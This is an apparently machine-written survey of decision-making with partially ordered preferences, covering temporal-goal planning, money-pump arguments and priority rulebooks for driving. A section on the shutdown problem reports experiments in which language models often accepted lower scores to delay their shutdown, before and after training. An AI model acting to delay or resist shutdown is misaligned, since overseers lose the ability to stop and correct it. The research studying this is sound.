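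Two policies can be compared by which one more often produces the better whole trip. At the junction, going gives the better trip 99 times in 100. But *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) points out that this comparison can produce cycles. Take nine outcomes, numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three policies that each produce three of them with equal probability. A gives 2, 4 or 9, B gives 1, 6 or 8, and C gives 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

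### Ranking classes of outcomes

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, developed a method for whole outcomes that avoids such cycles, and extended it in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024). Temporal goals are goals that can depend on the order of events. In the running example, Bob has a robot bee that pollinates his flowers, and he distinguishes four classes of outcome:

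- **p1:** The robot pollinates tulips first, then at least one other type.
- **p2:** It pollinates two types, starting with daisies or orchids.
- **p3:** It pollinates only tulips.
- **p4:** It pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

Bob ranks p1 above p2 and p3, and both of those above p4. He doesn't rank p2 against p3, so the graph is a diamond. (The papers draw its arrows from worse to better.)

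This graph ranks classes of outcome, while the earlier diamond ranked reward components. A trip has a value on every reward component, and an arrow between two components means that a gain on one outweighs any loss on the other. A run of the robot belongs to exactly one class, and an arrow between two classes means only that runs in one are better than runs in the other, not that the smallest extra chance of p1 outweighs a large extra chance of p4.

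### From goals to a policy

The 2024 method has six steps.

1. The designer writes each goal as a formula in a temporal logic, with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually". For p3, the formula requires the robot to pollinate no daisies or orchids until it pollinates tulips, and none afterwards.
2. An algorithm turns each formula into an automaton, which has finitely many states and reads the events of a run one at a time. The state it ends in shows whether the run met the goal.
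3. The algorithm runs these automata side by side, groups their combined states by the best goals met, and ranks the groups. The result is a preference automaton. For the garden, it has six states in four groups.
4. The planner combines the preference automaton with the Markov decision process. Each state of this product MDP records both the situation in the garden and the progress towards the goals. The robot's position alone wouldn't show which flowers it pollinated first.
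5. The planner lists the upward-closed sets of classes. If such a set contains a class, it also contains every better class. For each set, the planner creates one objective, which is the probability that the run ends in that set.
6. The planner finds a Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives.

The third step needs a rule for runs that meet several goals. The algorithm drops every goal that is outranked by another goal met in the same run. One run then ranks at or above a second if each of its remaining goals ranks at or above at least one of the second run's remaining goals. So if visiting A is better than visiting B, visiting both is exactly as good as visiting A alone.

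When A and B are unranked relative to each other, the rule oddly ranks visiting only A strictly above visiting both. The only goal in the A-only run is A, which ranks at or above A in the run that visits both. But that run also visits B, which doesn't rank at or above A. A designer can prevent this by adding "visit both" as a third goal above the other two. The garden avoids the problem because its classes don't overlap.

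The garden has four upward-closed sets that matter for comparing policies: {p1}, {p1, p2}, {p1, p3} and {p1, p2, p3}. The set of all four classes doesn't matter because it has probability 1 under every policy. Suppose a bold policy produces p1 to p4 with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a steady policy produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.

| Run ends in | Bold | Steady |
|---|---|---|
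| {p1} | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| {p1, p2} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {p1, p3} | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| {p1, p2, p3} | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Neither policy dominates the other, because the bold one is more likely to reach the best class and the steady one always avoids the worst. The steady policy would dominate a third policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, because it does at least as well on every row and better on three.

Rahmani and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives is non-dominated in the original problem. The proof is short because the objectives are the probabilities that the original problem compares. The method assumes that the planner knows the transition probabilities and that every run ends.

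The planner can search for such policies with a weighted sum. Each class is worth the total weight of the sets that contain it, so better classes are worth more if all the weights are positive. Finite weights are enough here because no arrow requires an arbitrarily small gain to outweigh a large loss. They fail for expected returns on ranked reward components, where the ranking does require this.

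### Three stochastic orders

A stochastic order is a rule for ranking probability distributions over ordered outcomes. Rahmani and colleagues use three that William Massey described in 1987. The three orders differ in which upward-closed sets of outcomes they use to compare distributions.

- The strong order compares all of them.
- The weak order compares one set for each class, consisting of that class and everything better. In the garden, this leaves out {p1, p2, p3}.
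- The weak* order also compares one set for each class, consisting of everything that is neither that class nor worse than it. In the garden, this leaves out {p1}.

If the classes form a chain, all three orders give the same results. In the diamond, they differ on the bold and steady policies. The bold policy dominates when the last row of the table is left out, the steady policy dominates when the first row is left out, and neither dominates under the strong order. The 2024 paper includes a pair of distributions with the same three results.

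The reversal comes from hidden assumptions about how much each class is worth. Suppose p4 is worth 0 and the other values follow Bob's ranking. Under the weak order, one policy is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high for every such assignment of values in which p1 is worth at least as much as p2 and p3 combined. The weak* order uses the same test, but for the assignments in which p1 is worth at most as much as p2 and p3 combined. The strong order uses both kinds of assignment.

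If p1, p2 and p3 are worth 1, 0.8 and 0.7, the steady policy has an expected value of 0.77 and the bold one 0.62. If p2 and p3 are each worth only 0.2, the bold policy has the higher expected value, 0.46 compared with 0.28. Bob's graph is consistent with both sets of values, so it gives no reason to rank either policy higher. The strong order, which Rahmani and colleagues call conservative, leaves more pairs unranked than the other two orders, but the extra rankings under those two depend on a judgement that Bob never made.

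The result about values holds for the strong order in general. According to *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (2024), one distribution ranks at or above another exactly when its expected value is at least as high under every bounded scoring of outcomes that respects their order. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) traces this equivalence to work by Strassen in 1965 and by Kamae and colleagues in 1977. *Stochastic order on metric spaces and the ordered Kantorovich monad* (2018) describes the order as requiring that the lower distribution can be turned into the higher one by moving probability only upwards. Turning the bold policy's distribution into the steady one's would require moving 0.3 up from p4 but also 0.3 down from p1, so the strong order doesn't rank them.

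As with the dominance rule, one policy ranks at or above another under the strong order exactly when it does so under every linear extension. This is because every upward-closed set is the top part of some linear extension, which we can build by listing the set's members first and the remaining classes afterwards.

The disadvantage of the strong order is that it can need many more objectives than the weak order. For ten classes with no arrows between them, the strong order needs 1,022 objectives, one for each upward-closed set except the empty set and the full set, while the weak order needs only 10.

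### The garden experiments

The robot has enough charge for 12 steps. It must hide when a bird enters its cell, and it can't pollinate in the rain. Reaching p1 takes at least 12 steps, so even with reliable steering, every policy has less than a 0.25 probability of reaching it.

For each order, Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random weight vectors and computed the best policy for each vector. (The 2022 paper used 100 vectors and only the weak order.) No policy in a sample dominated another, as expected from the theorem. This checks the software but doesn't test whether Bob would like the policies. The weights had a large effect on the policies' outcomes. Among ten policies listed for the weak order, the probability of p2 ranges from 0.011 to 0.806, and that of p3 from 0.119 to 0.741.

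They also compared reliable steering with steering that moves the robot in the intended direction only 70 per cent of the time. These are the results when all sets have equal weights:

| Steering | Order | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | All three | 0.241 | 0.053 | 0.699 | 0.007 |
| Unreliable | Weak | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| Unreliable | Strong | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
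| Unreliable | Weak* | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

With reliable steering, the robot heads for the tulips, which it can pollinate in seven steps, and then tries for another type. With unreliable steering, both parts of this plan become less likely to succeed, and the robot mostly settles for p2.

The last three rows differ because equal weights assign different values to the classes under each order. In the weak order, p2 and p3 are each worth a third of p1. This rises to half in the strong order and two thirds in the weak* order, so the robot has less and less reason to try for p1. All three policies are non-dominated even under the strong order, because each maximises an expected value that respects Bob's ranking.

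The product MDP had 36,649 states. With unreliable steering, the 2022 program took about 40 minutes to build the models, while the 2024 program took about 5 seconds on a newer computer. Neither paper compares the method with a planner that uses a total order.

### Opponents and unknown environments

*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) extends preference automata to games between two players with opposite preferences. It gives rank 0 to every outcome that no other outcome beats, removes those outcomes, gives rank 1 to the unbeaten ones among the rest, and so on. A player then looks for a strategy that guarantees the lowest possible rank with probability 1, whatever the opponent does. The car at the junction would wait under this standard, however small the chance of a collision.

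Ranks make the problem easier to solve, but using ranks also orders outcomes that the preferences leave unordered. In one of the paper's examples, v1 is better than v2, and v3 and v5 are both better than v4. The preferences don't order v2 and v3, but v3 gets rank 0 and v2 gets rank 1, so a player who could guarantee either would choose v3.

In the paper's test, one drone tries to deliver three packages on a 5 × 5 grid while another tries to stop it. The first drone prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 or only package 3, and prefers delivering both packages 2 and 3 to delivering just one of them. The outcome depends mostly on the first drone's starting cell. From some cells it can guarantee a top-ranked outcome, and from others the opponent can prevent every delivery.

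Kulkarni and colleagues also argue that such strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can improve their worst outcome by changing strategy alone. Their proof uses a lemma that an outcome's ranks for the two players always add up to the same number. The lemma fails if an outcome is incomparable to all the others, because that outcome has rank 0 for both players, while any outcome that beats or loses to another has a positive rank for at least one player.

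In *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (Probine, Kulkarni and Topcu, 2025), the players' preferences needn't be opposite, and each player keeps theirs private. For each possible final outcome, each player reports the states from which they can't force an outcome they strictly prefer to it. A player can stop before the reports reveal a chosen secret. If nobody stops, the protocol either finds an equilibrium or shows that none exists. The paper covers only deterministic games.

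Learning without a known model of the environment has received less attention. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains players in games with unknown transition probabilities. It turns each player's goal into an automaton and gives a reward at the end of a run, so the expected return determines the probability of meeting the goal. However, each player has a single goal with a required probability rather than a partial order of goals. *RLAF* (2025) uses automata to rank runs and trains a reward model on the rankings. If the reward model gives each run a single number, it cannot leave any pair of runs unranked, as a partial order can.

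The same end-of-run rewards could work for Bob's preferences. The robot would receive a reward vector with a 1 for each upward-closed set that contains the class of its run and a 0 for every other set. A multi-objective learning algorithm could then estimate the probabilities from experience, as long as the robot tracks the automaton's state. The main difficulty would probably be that all the rewards arrive at the end, after up to 12 steps in the garden and many more in a realistic task.

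## Choosing between incomparable options

An agent may still have several options left after applying the dominance rule. In the obstacle example, the car must still choose between the two trajectories that the diamond keeps: b, which stays in its lane but passes too close, and c, which leaves enough room but crosses the line.

A self-driving car can choose at random between incomparable options, as Pr-IQN does at every step. This adds no priority that the designer didn't choose, and over many trips neither clearance nor lane keeping is always sacrificed. But passengers can't predict what the car will do, and a car that chooses again at every step may swing out, pull back in and swing out again.

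A fixed linear extension makes the car predictable and lets it use any lexicographic algorithm. It also imposes a ranking of clearance against lane keeping that nobody chose, and rules out compromises such as trajectory e. The designer can keep the compromises by extending the order over outcomes instead of the order over components. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes this method, which lists the options so that better ones always come after worse ones and uses each option's position as its utility. There are usually several such lists, and any non-dominated option, including e, comes last in at least one of them.

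The car can also keep to its current course until a strictly better option comes up. This prevents it from switching back and forth between incomparable options, but the result depends on where the car started.

Finally, the car can ask a person to choose. This suits a designer who wouldn't be content to let the car pick either option. A person has time to answer when a planner prepares routes overnight, but not when a car has half a second to steer.

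### How single steps add up to a loss

Whichever method the agent uses, it matters whether it compares single steps or whole plans. Take three outcomes under the diamond:

A+ = (0, 1, 0, 1), A = (0, 1, 0, 0), B = (0, 0, 1, 0).

A+ beats A because it has an extra point of r4. B is better than both on r3 but worse on r2, so it is incomparable with both.

Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A, and B is incomparable to both. The agent starts with A+ and may swap it for B, then may swap B for A. If it decides each swap by tossing a fair coin, it keeps A+ half the time, ends with B a quarter of the time and ends with A a quarter of the time. It therefore sometimes ends with A when it could have kept A+, even though neither choice was between a better option and a worse one.

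Comparing whole policies rules this out. Of the three fixed plans, which end in A+, B and A, the one ending in A+ dominates the one ending in A. The coin-tossing policy is also dominated on expected returns. It averages (0, 0.75, 0.25, 0.5), while a policy that keeps A+ on three quarters of runs and moves to B and stays there on the rest averages (0, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75). The agent can still choose at random, as long as it picks one non-dominated policy and then follows it.

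The table adds a second sequence, in which the agent starts with A and can reach A+ only through B.

| Rule | Starts with A+, may swap for B, then A | Starts with A, may swap for B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at each step | A+ ½, B ¼, A ¼ | A ½, B ¼, A+ ¼ |
| Swap only for something strictly better | A+ | A |
| Chain r1, r2, r3, r4, looking ahead | A+ | A+ |
| Chain r1, r3, r2, r4, looking ahead | B | B |
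| Any non-dominated plan | A+ or B | A+ or B |

Pr-IQN could do worse than the coin-tossing agent in the first sequence. Its training target for r2 is computed as if the agent will later take A, and its target for r3 as if the agent will keep B. Ignoring discounting, the targets therefore give the move to B a value of (0, 1, 1, 0). This ranks above A+, because the gain on r3 makes up for the loss on r4. The agent would always give up A+, and would then end up with A half the time.

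### Do money pumps show that gaps are irrational?

Losses like this are central to a wider argument about whether incomplete preferences are defective. A common claim in AI safety is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow strategies that are worse than others available to it. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems usually cited for this claim establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, identifies which preferences a utility function can represent but does not involve losses.

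When an agent can't compare two options, its preferences have a gap. Thornley distinguishes a gap from a tie by slightly improving one option, which would break a tie but may leave a gap open. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar. In the diamond, an extra point of r4 doesn't close the gap between A and B, but an extra point of r1 does.

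The swaps from A+ to B to A are a standard money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with less than they could have kept for free. This one doesn't force the loss, because the agent could refuse either trade without going against its preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, constructs one that forces the loss. He first argues that knowingly paying for something you could have kept is irrational, so at least one of the two swaps must be a mistake. It can't be the second, because A+ is no longer available by then and only the remaining options should count. So the first swap is the mistake, and a careful agent refuses any option that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better.

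This caution is what the forcing pump exploits. Here it is with outcomes from the diamond, for an agent that starts with (0, 1, 0, 2):

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ends with (0, 1, 0, 1) | goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | ends with (0, 1, 0, 0) | goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | ends with (0, 0, 1, 1) | goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | ends with (0, 0, 1, 0) | keeps (0, 1, 0, 2) |

The agent knows all four offers in advance and reasons backwards.

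1. At offer 4, the two outcomes are incomparable, so it might choose either.
2. At offer 3, refusing might lead to (0, 0, 1, 0), which is worse than the (0, 0, 1, 1) on offer, and can't lead to anything better. The agent would accept.
3. At offer 2, the choice is therefore between (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). These are incomparable, so it might choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might lead to (0, 1, 0, 0), which is worse than the (0, 1, 0, 1) on offer, and can't lead to anything better. The agent accepts.

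It has given up a point of r4 that it would have kept by refusing every offer.

The argument depends on the assumption that only the remaining options should count. Thornley instead proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has swapped A+ for B refuses A. In the four-offer pump, an agent that has refused (0, 0, 1, 1) won't later take (0, 0, 1, 0), so refusing no longer carries the risk that the argument relied on. Thornley shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

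Gustafsson answers that an option you have turned down is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what you do next. His argument is about what rationality requires, but Thornley asks whether capable artificial agents will in fact have complete preferences. An agent that remembers what it refused avoids the losses whether or not it counts as rational.

### Vetoes and contracts

Wentworth's 2019 essay also defended incomplete preferences, by reading "no preference" as "keep what you have". Such an agent behaves like a committee in which every member can veto a trade. The committee for the diamond needs two members, one for each linear extension, because one outcome ranks above another exactly when both extensions rank it higher. This committee never trades A+ for B, so the standard money pump doesn't work on it.

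It fails in the second sequence, however, because one member vetoes the swap from A to B and the committee never reaches A+. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) withdrew the earlier defence for this kind of reason, and argues that the members would do better by signing a contract. Suppose the committee starts with A half the time and B half the time, and can then swap A for B and later B for A+. With vetoes, it keeps whatever it started with. Under the contract, it always accepts the first swap and tosses a coin once to decide whether to accept the second. It still ends with B half the time, but the other half it ends with A+ instead of A.

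Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these has a reason to commit itself to more complete preferences, and that this reason disappears only when a utility function describes its choices. They list several weak points in their argument, including that the system's members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign a contract, and that the contract may fail if the members expect different offers.

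### A rule for whole plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) replies that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid such losses if they use a suitable rule for choosing plans. The rule builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Bradley's static rule, strong maximality, drops every option that is worse than another, then drops any option that ties with a dropped one. Under the dominance rule, the second step removes no further options, because any option that ties with a dropped one is also worse than some other option.

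Petersen's version for sequences, dynamic strong maximality, has two conditions. A plan is permissible at some point in the sequence if:

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
- no other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

Suppose the agent has swapped A+ for B. Keeping B and moving on to A both meet the first condition. Only keeping B meets the second, because at the start A+ ranked above the plan that ends in A, while nothing ranked above the plan that ends in B. So the agent keeps B.

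Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a plan worse than another it could have followed. In one version of the proof, the agent can replan at every step, but the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A second version drops that assumption for agents that predict their own later choices.

In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that such an agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone to the water instead. Repeated fresh choices can reveal that the agent's preferences are incomplete. Offered A, A+ and B, the agent may take either A+ or B, and a complete ranking can allow for this only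 by tying them. If B+ = (0, 0, 1, 1) is also on offer, a ranking that ties A+ with B must put B+ above A+, yet the agent may still choose A+.

Petersen's example shows that the preferences remain incomplete, but Wentworth's point applies when behaviour within a single run matters. An agent that has settled on one plan may resist being moved to another, even if it could equally well have started with that one. Petersen agrees that the rule alone wouldn't make an agent accept being shut down.

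### What these rules cost

An agent that came to B from A+ must refuse A, while one that started at B may accept it. Both agents have the same priorities and are now in the same state, so that state isn't enough to predict what they will do. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the choice. A designer can add the refused options to the state, which makes it larger, or fix a whole policy in advance, which makes the choices in different states depend on one another. For example, a policy that moves from A+ to B must then stay at B.

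Comparing whole plans also takes far more computation than testing single actions, as it does in a topological MDP.

Unexpected options cause a further problem. Suppose the agent chooses B over A+, thinking the choice is final, and is then offered A. An extended version of Petersen's rule makes it refuse, so it reliably picks B over A even though the two are incomparable. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves a limit on it. If the options fall into classes, with all options comparable within a class and none comparable across classes, the agent can still choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

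The diamond doesn't meet that condition. The outcome (0, 1, 1, 0) is better than both A and B, so it would have to share a class with each of them, but A and B are incomparable. Petersen's guarantee against losses still applies to the diamond, but this limit on trammelling does not.

### Gaps that designers want

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from the shutdown problem, which is to design capable agents that shut down when asked and don't interfere with the request. An agent that prefers a longer run to a shorter one has a reason to resist shutdown. If the two runs are exactly equal in value, any small improvement to one of them breaks the tie. If they are incomparable, the agent can still lack a preference between them after such an improvement.

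In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Combined with other conditions, this implies neutrality: roughly, that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also studies the shutdown problem, using a game in which a machine receives a person's preferences together with a shutdown instruction.

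The training method places an agent in the same situation many times. Each time, its reward is its score divided by the best possible score for the length it chose, multiplied by a factor that shrinks the more often it has already chosen that length. The best strategy is to vary the length at random and score as high as possible within each. Thornley et al. (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested this on simple agents that move around a grid. Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, extended it to deep reinforcement learning and to four language models. They reran the language-model tests in October 2026, after finding that the order of the options had partly caused the earlier results.

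The models learned to vary the length, and still chose the better work within each length almost every time. On a scale where an even split between two lengths scores 1, they scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on new tasks, while models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06.

A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down, which the training had not covered. In one example, a model has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75 per cent, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. This trade raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent refuses it, because its score would be lower whether shutdown came early or late. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model accepted the trade.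 In the low-gain test, accepting raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Low-gain test, ordinary reward | Low-gain test, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

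Training moved all four models in the intended direction, but in the main test each still paid in about two thirds or more of its answers. Added randomness alone doesn't explain the change, because it would push the payment rates towards 50 per cent, and two models fell below that in the low-gain test.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality sacrifices too much performance. An agent trained this way still chooses at random between a shorter run that would let it collect one coin and a longer run that would let it collect a thousand. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing each run only with the best run of the same length, so their measure doesn't include this loss. They acknowledge that this differs from overall performance, which they plan to test. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too.

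These gaps differ from the ones in a priority graph. In the diamond, the gap between clearance and lane keeping exists because nobody ranked them, and the designer may be content with a car that always favours one. Shutdown training aims to create the gap, and an agent that always favoured longer runs would defeat that aim. An improvement in safety also closes any gap in the diamond, while no improvement is supposed to close the gap between runs of different lengths.

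A priority graph would not produce neutrality either. Suppose a designer assigns the scores from early and late shutdown to separate components, with no arrow between them. In the example above, leaving the chances alone has expected returns of (1.95, 3.15), and giving up 2 points to change them has (0.25, 5.25). The dominance rule leaves these incomparable, so the agent may make the trade. A neutral agent must refuse it, because it compares the scores at each length, 3 with 1 and 9 with 7, before weighting them by probability.

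## Priorities learned from and tested against human judgement

Designers usually choose the arrows in a priority graph themselves, and other people may not share their priorities. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested an expert rulebook for driving against the opinions of ordinary drivers. They simulated 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways for the car to get through, and asked 65 people to watch pairs of videos from the same scenario and pick the more reasonable driving. The study collected 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

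The rulebook has 14 rules and ranks avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users highest. Experts designed it without seeing the answers. It leaves four of the 91 pairs of rules unranked, including the pair made up of clearance on the left and clearance on the right.

Helou and colleagues combined the votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each video a score so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people choose one over the other. They counted the higher-scoring video as the crowd's choice. The rulebook ranked 1,564 of the pairs and matched the crowd's choice on 78.9 per cent of them. For the other 118 pairs, they used a small decision tree trained on the votes.

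| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for unranked pairs | 78.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% |
| Logistic regression (a learned weighted sum) | 79.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% |
| Median individual viewer | 84.1% |

The first three methods differ by less than their own variation between test splits, so the hierarchy predicted the crowd's judgements about as well as learned weights did. Some serious mistakes don't show up in average agreement, however. In one pair, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Of 34 viewers, 29 thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable, and the rulebook gives the same answer. Logistic regression and the random forest both favoured hitting the pedestrian.

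The rulebook fails differently on another pair of videos, in which the car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook gives priority to staying on the correct side, so it ranks the close pass higher, but all 14 viewers chose the other video. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-priority rule when they fall below a threshold, which could be learned from data.

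### Searching for better priorities

*ScenicRules* uses the same votes to test a rulebook that ranks groups of rules. The order is safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules such as clearance, predictable behaviour, and precautions. It matched the crowd on 80.9 per cent of pairs. The researchers also developed a search that adjusts the order:

1. Start with the experts' order and measure its agreement with the votes.
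2. Try swapping each pair of groups, one swap at a time.
3. Keep the swap that raises agreement most.
4. Repeat until no swap helps.

A conservative variant swaps only adjacent groups, which keeps the result closer to the experts' order. It can miss an improvement that needs two swaps if the first doesn't help alone. The researchers ran both versions separately for each scenario and kept the safety-critical rules at the top, which left 24 possible orders.

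| Priorities | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| One order for all scenarios | 80.97% |
| An order for each scenario, neighbouring swaps only | 85.08% |
| An order for each scenario, any swaps | 85.97% |
| The best of all 24 orders for each scenario | 85.97% |

They conclude that people's priorities depend on the context. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the search apparently chose each order using the same votes that were then used to score that order. The experts' order is one of the 24, so agreement could not fall. The gain of 5 percentage points is about 84 pairs, or less than one per scenario. A fairer test would choose each scenario's order using some of its pairs and score it on the rest.

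In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The original order favours swerving to leave more room, but most viewers wanted the car to hold its course, so the search moved predictable behaviour above clearance. The researchers suggest the viewers may have cared about who caused the lack of room. If so, the designer could split the clearance rule by fault, as Censi and colleagues did with collisions, and keep the original order.

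The definition of a rule can also matter as much as its rank. When the researchers used the car's centre instead of its whole body to judge whether it was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's choice changed on 69 pairs and agreement fell to 78.95 per cent.

### Do the votes favour a partial order?

None of these results shows whether the experts were right to leave some rules unranked. Xiao and colleagues suggest using local data or empirical studies to refine a preorder into a total order. Helou and colleagues' rulebook has only 12 linear extensions, so scoring each against the votes would be easy, but they don't report doing so.

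The scores couldn't differ by much. Every linear extension agrees with the rulebook on the 1,564 pairs that the rulebook ranks, so it matches the crowd on about 1,234 of those. Its overall agreement must be between 73 and 80 per cent, depending on how many of the other 118 pairs it gets right.

The decision tree's results imply that it matched the crowd on roughly 70 per cent of those 118 pairs, so the viewers weren't choosing at random. In one conflict between left and right clearance, 11 of 14 viewers chose the same video, but they may have been comparing the sizes of the two violations rather than ranking one side above the other. Some of the 118 pairs are ties rather than gaps, because Helou and colleagues count two videos as incomparable when neither breaks any rule, while the dominance rule treats them as equal.

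The votes couldn't have revealed a gap in the ordering, because viewers had to choose one video and Bradley–Terry scores always produce a total preorder. In 180 pairs, the vote was 60 to 40 or closer. Those viewers may have found the choice hard, or they may have split into two groups with firm, opposite opinions.

*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) compares 146 votes with rankings based on three criteria: a trajectory score, the final distance to the target and the length of the path. Prioritising the criteria in that order matches 84.9 per cent of the votes, and swapping the last two lowers this to 72.6 per cent. This is evidence for giving distance priority over length, although the whole difference comes from two scenarios.

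The votes provide no evidence about how the first two criteria rank against each other, because whenever one of them differs, the other ties. An order that swapped those two, or left them unranked with both above length, would match the same votes. The evidence so far supports some priorities over others, but it doesn't favour partial orders over total ones.

### Inferring a lexicographic order

Priorities can also be inferred directly from choices. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, learn both the rewards and their order. They treat each choice as partly random. For reward i, the probability that a judge finds x noticeably better than y is

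Pᵢ(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))),

where εᵢ is a tolerance and αᵢ measures how consistent the judge is. The probability that x is noticeably worse has the same form with x and y swapped. Otherwise, the two seem about equal, and the judge moves on to the next reward:

P(x chosen) = P₁(better) + P₁(equal) × P₂(better) + …

Suppose every α is 1, every ε is 2, and x and y have the same first reward. On that reward, the judge finds them about equal with probability 0.76 and wrongly finds x better with probability 0.12. If x is 3 points ahead on the second reward, the judge finds x better on that reward with probability 0.73, and so chooses x overall with probability 0.12 + 0.76 × 0.73 = 0.68. The learning algorithm adjusts the rewards and tolerances to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Nobody has to specify in advance which consideration comes first.

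Hüyük and colleagues applied the method to liver transplants in the United States. They inferred about 2.45 million comparisons from which patients received livers and which were passed over. For each patient, they estimated benefit (the extra days of life from a transplant) and need (how soon the patient would die without one). With a single reward, each day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. With two ordered rewards, need came first. If one patient's need exceeded another's by more than about 65 days, almost no difference in benefit could make up for it.

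This fits how the system works, since hospitals receive offers based on how sick their patients are, and doctors can then decline an organ to wait for a more beneficial one. The method therefore recovered a real priority. In a simulated cancer-treatment task, it predicted 92.4 per cent of choices, compared with 89.1 per cent for a single reward. However, the simulated judge followed the same lexicographic model that the method assumes.

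The model also can't leave two rewards unranked. If a judge really considered them incomparable, the method would have to represent this as inconsistency or a wide tolerance.

### Inferring a graph from good and bad examples

In *Discovering Relative Importance of Skyline Attributes*, Mindolin and Chomicki infer a partial order of priorities among attributes. A person marks some items in a database as good and others as bad. The task is to find priorities under which no item beats a good one and every bad item loses to a good one.

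Suppose Mary, the car buyer from the skyline example, likes the 2008 Ford and dislikes the Kia.

- The Ford must beat the Kia. The Kia is better only on price, so price must rank below make or year.
- The 2008 BMW must not beat the Ford. The BMW is the better make and the Ford is cheaper, so price must not rank below make.

Year must therefore rank above price. The other cars add no further requirements.

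The problem is easy with good examples alone, because they only rule out arrows. If another item Pareto-dominates a good example, no set of priorities can fix this, since adding arrows never removes a ranking. Otherwise, the graph without arrows works, and the algorithm adds arrows to it, one attribute at a time, as long as no item beats a good example. It never has to backtrack, because more arrows can't repair a violation. Its running time is at most proportional to the number of constraints times the cube of the number of attributes.

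Bad examples create choices, such as whether to rank price below make or below year, and a choice that works for one example may conflict with another. Mindolin and Chomicki prove that deciding whether suitable priorities exist is then NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose answers are easy to check.

They prove this by translating the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether variables can be made true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "p or not q", holds.

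1. Each variable gets one attribute for "true" and one for "false". All the variables share another attribute, c.
2. The examples require at least one attribute in each pair to rank above c. Further constraints prevent both from doing so, which gives the variable a single truth value.
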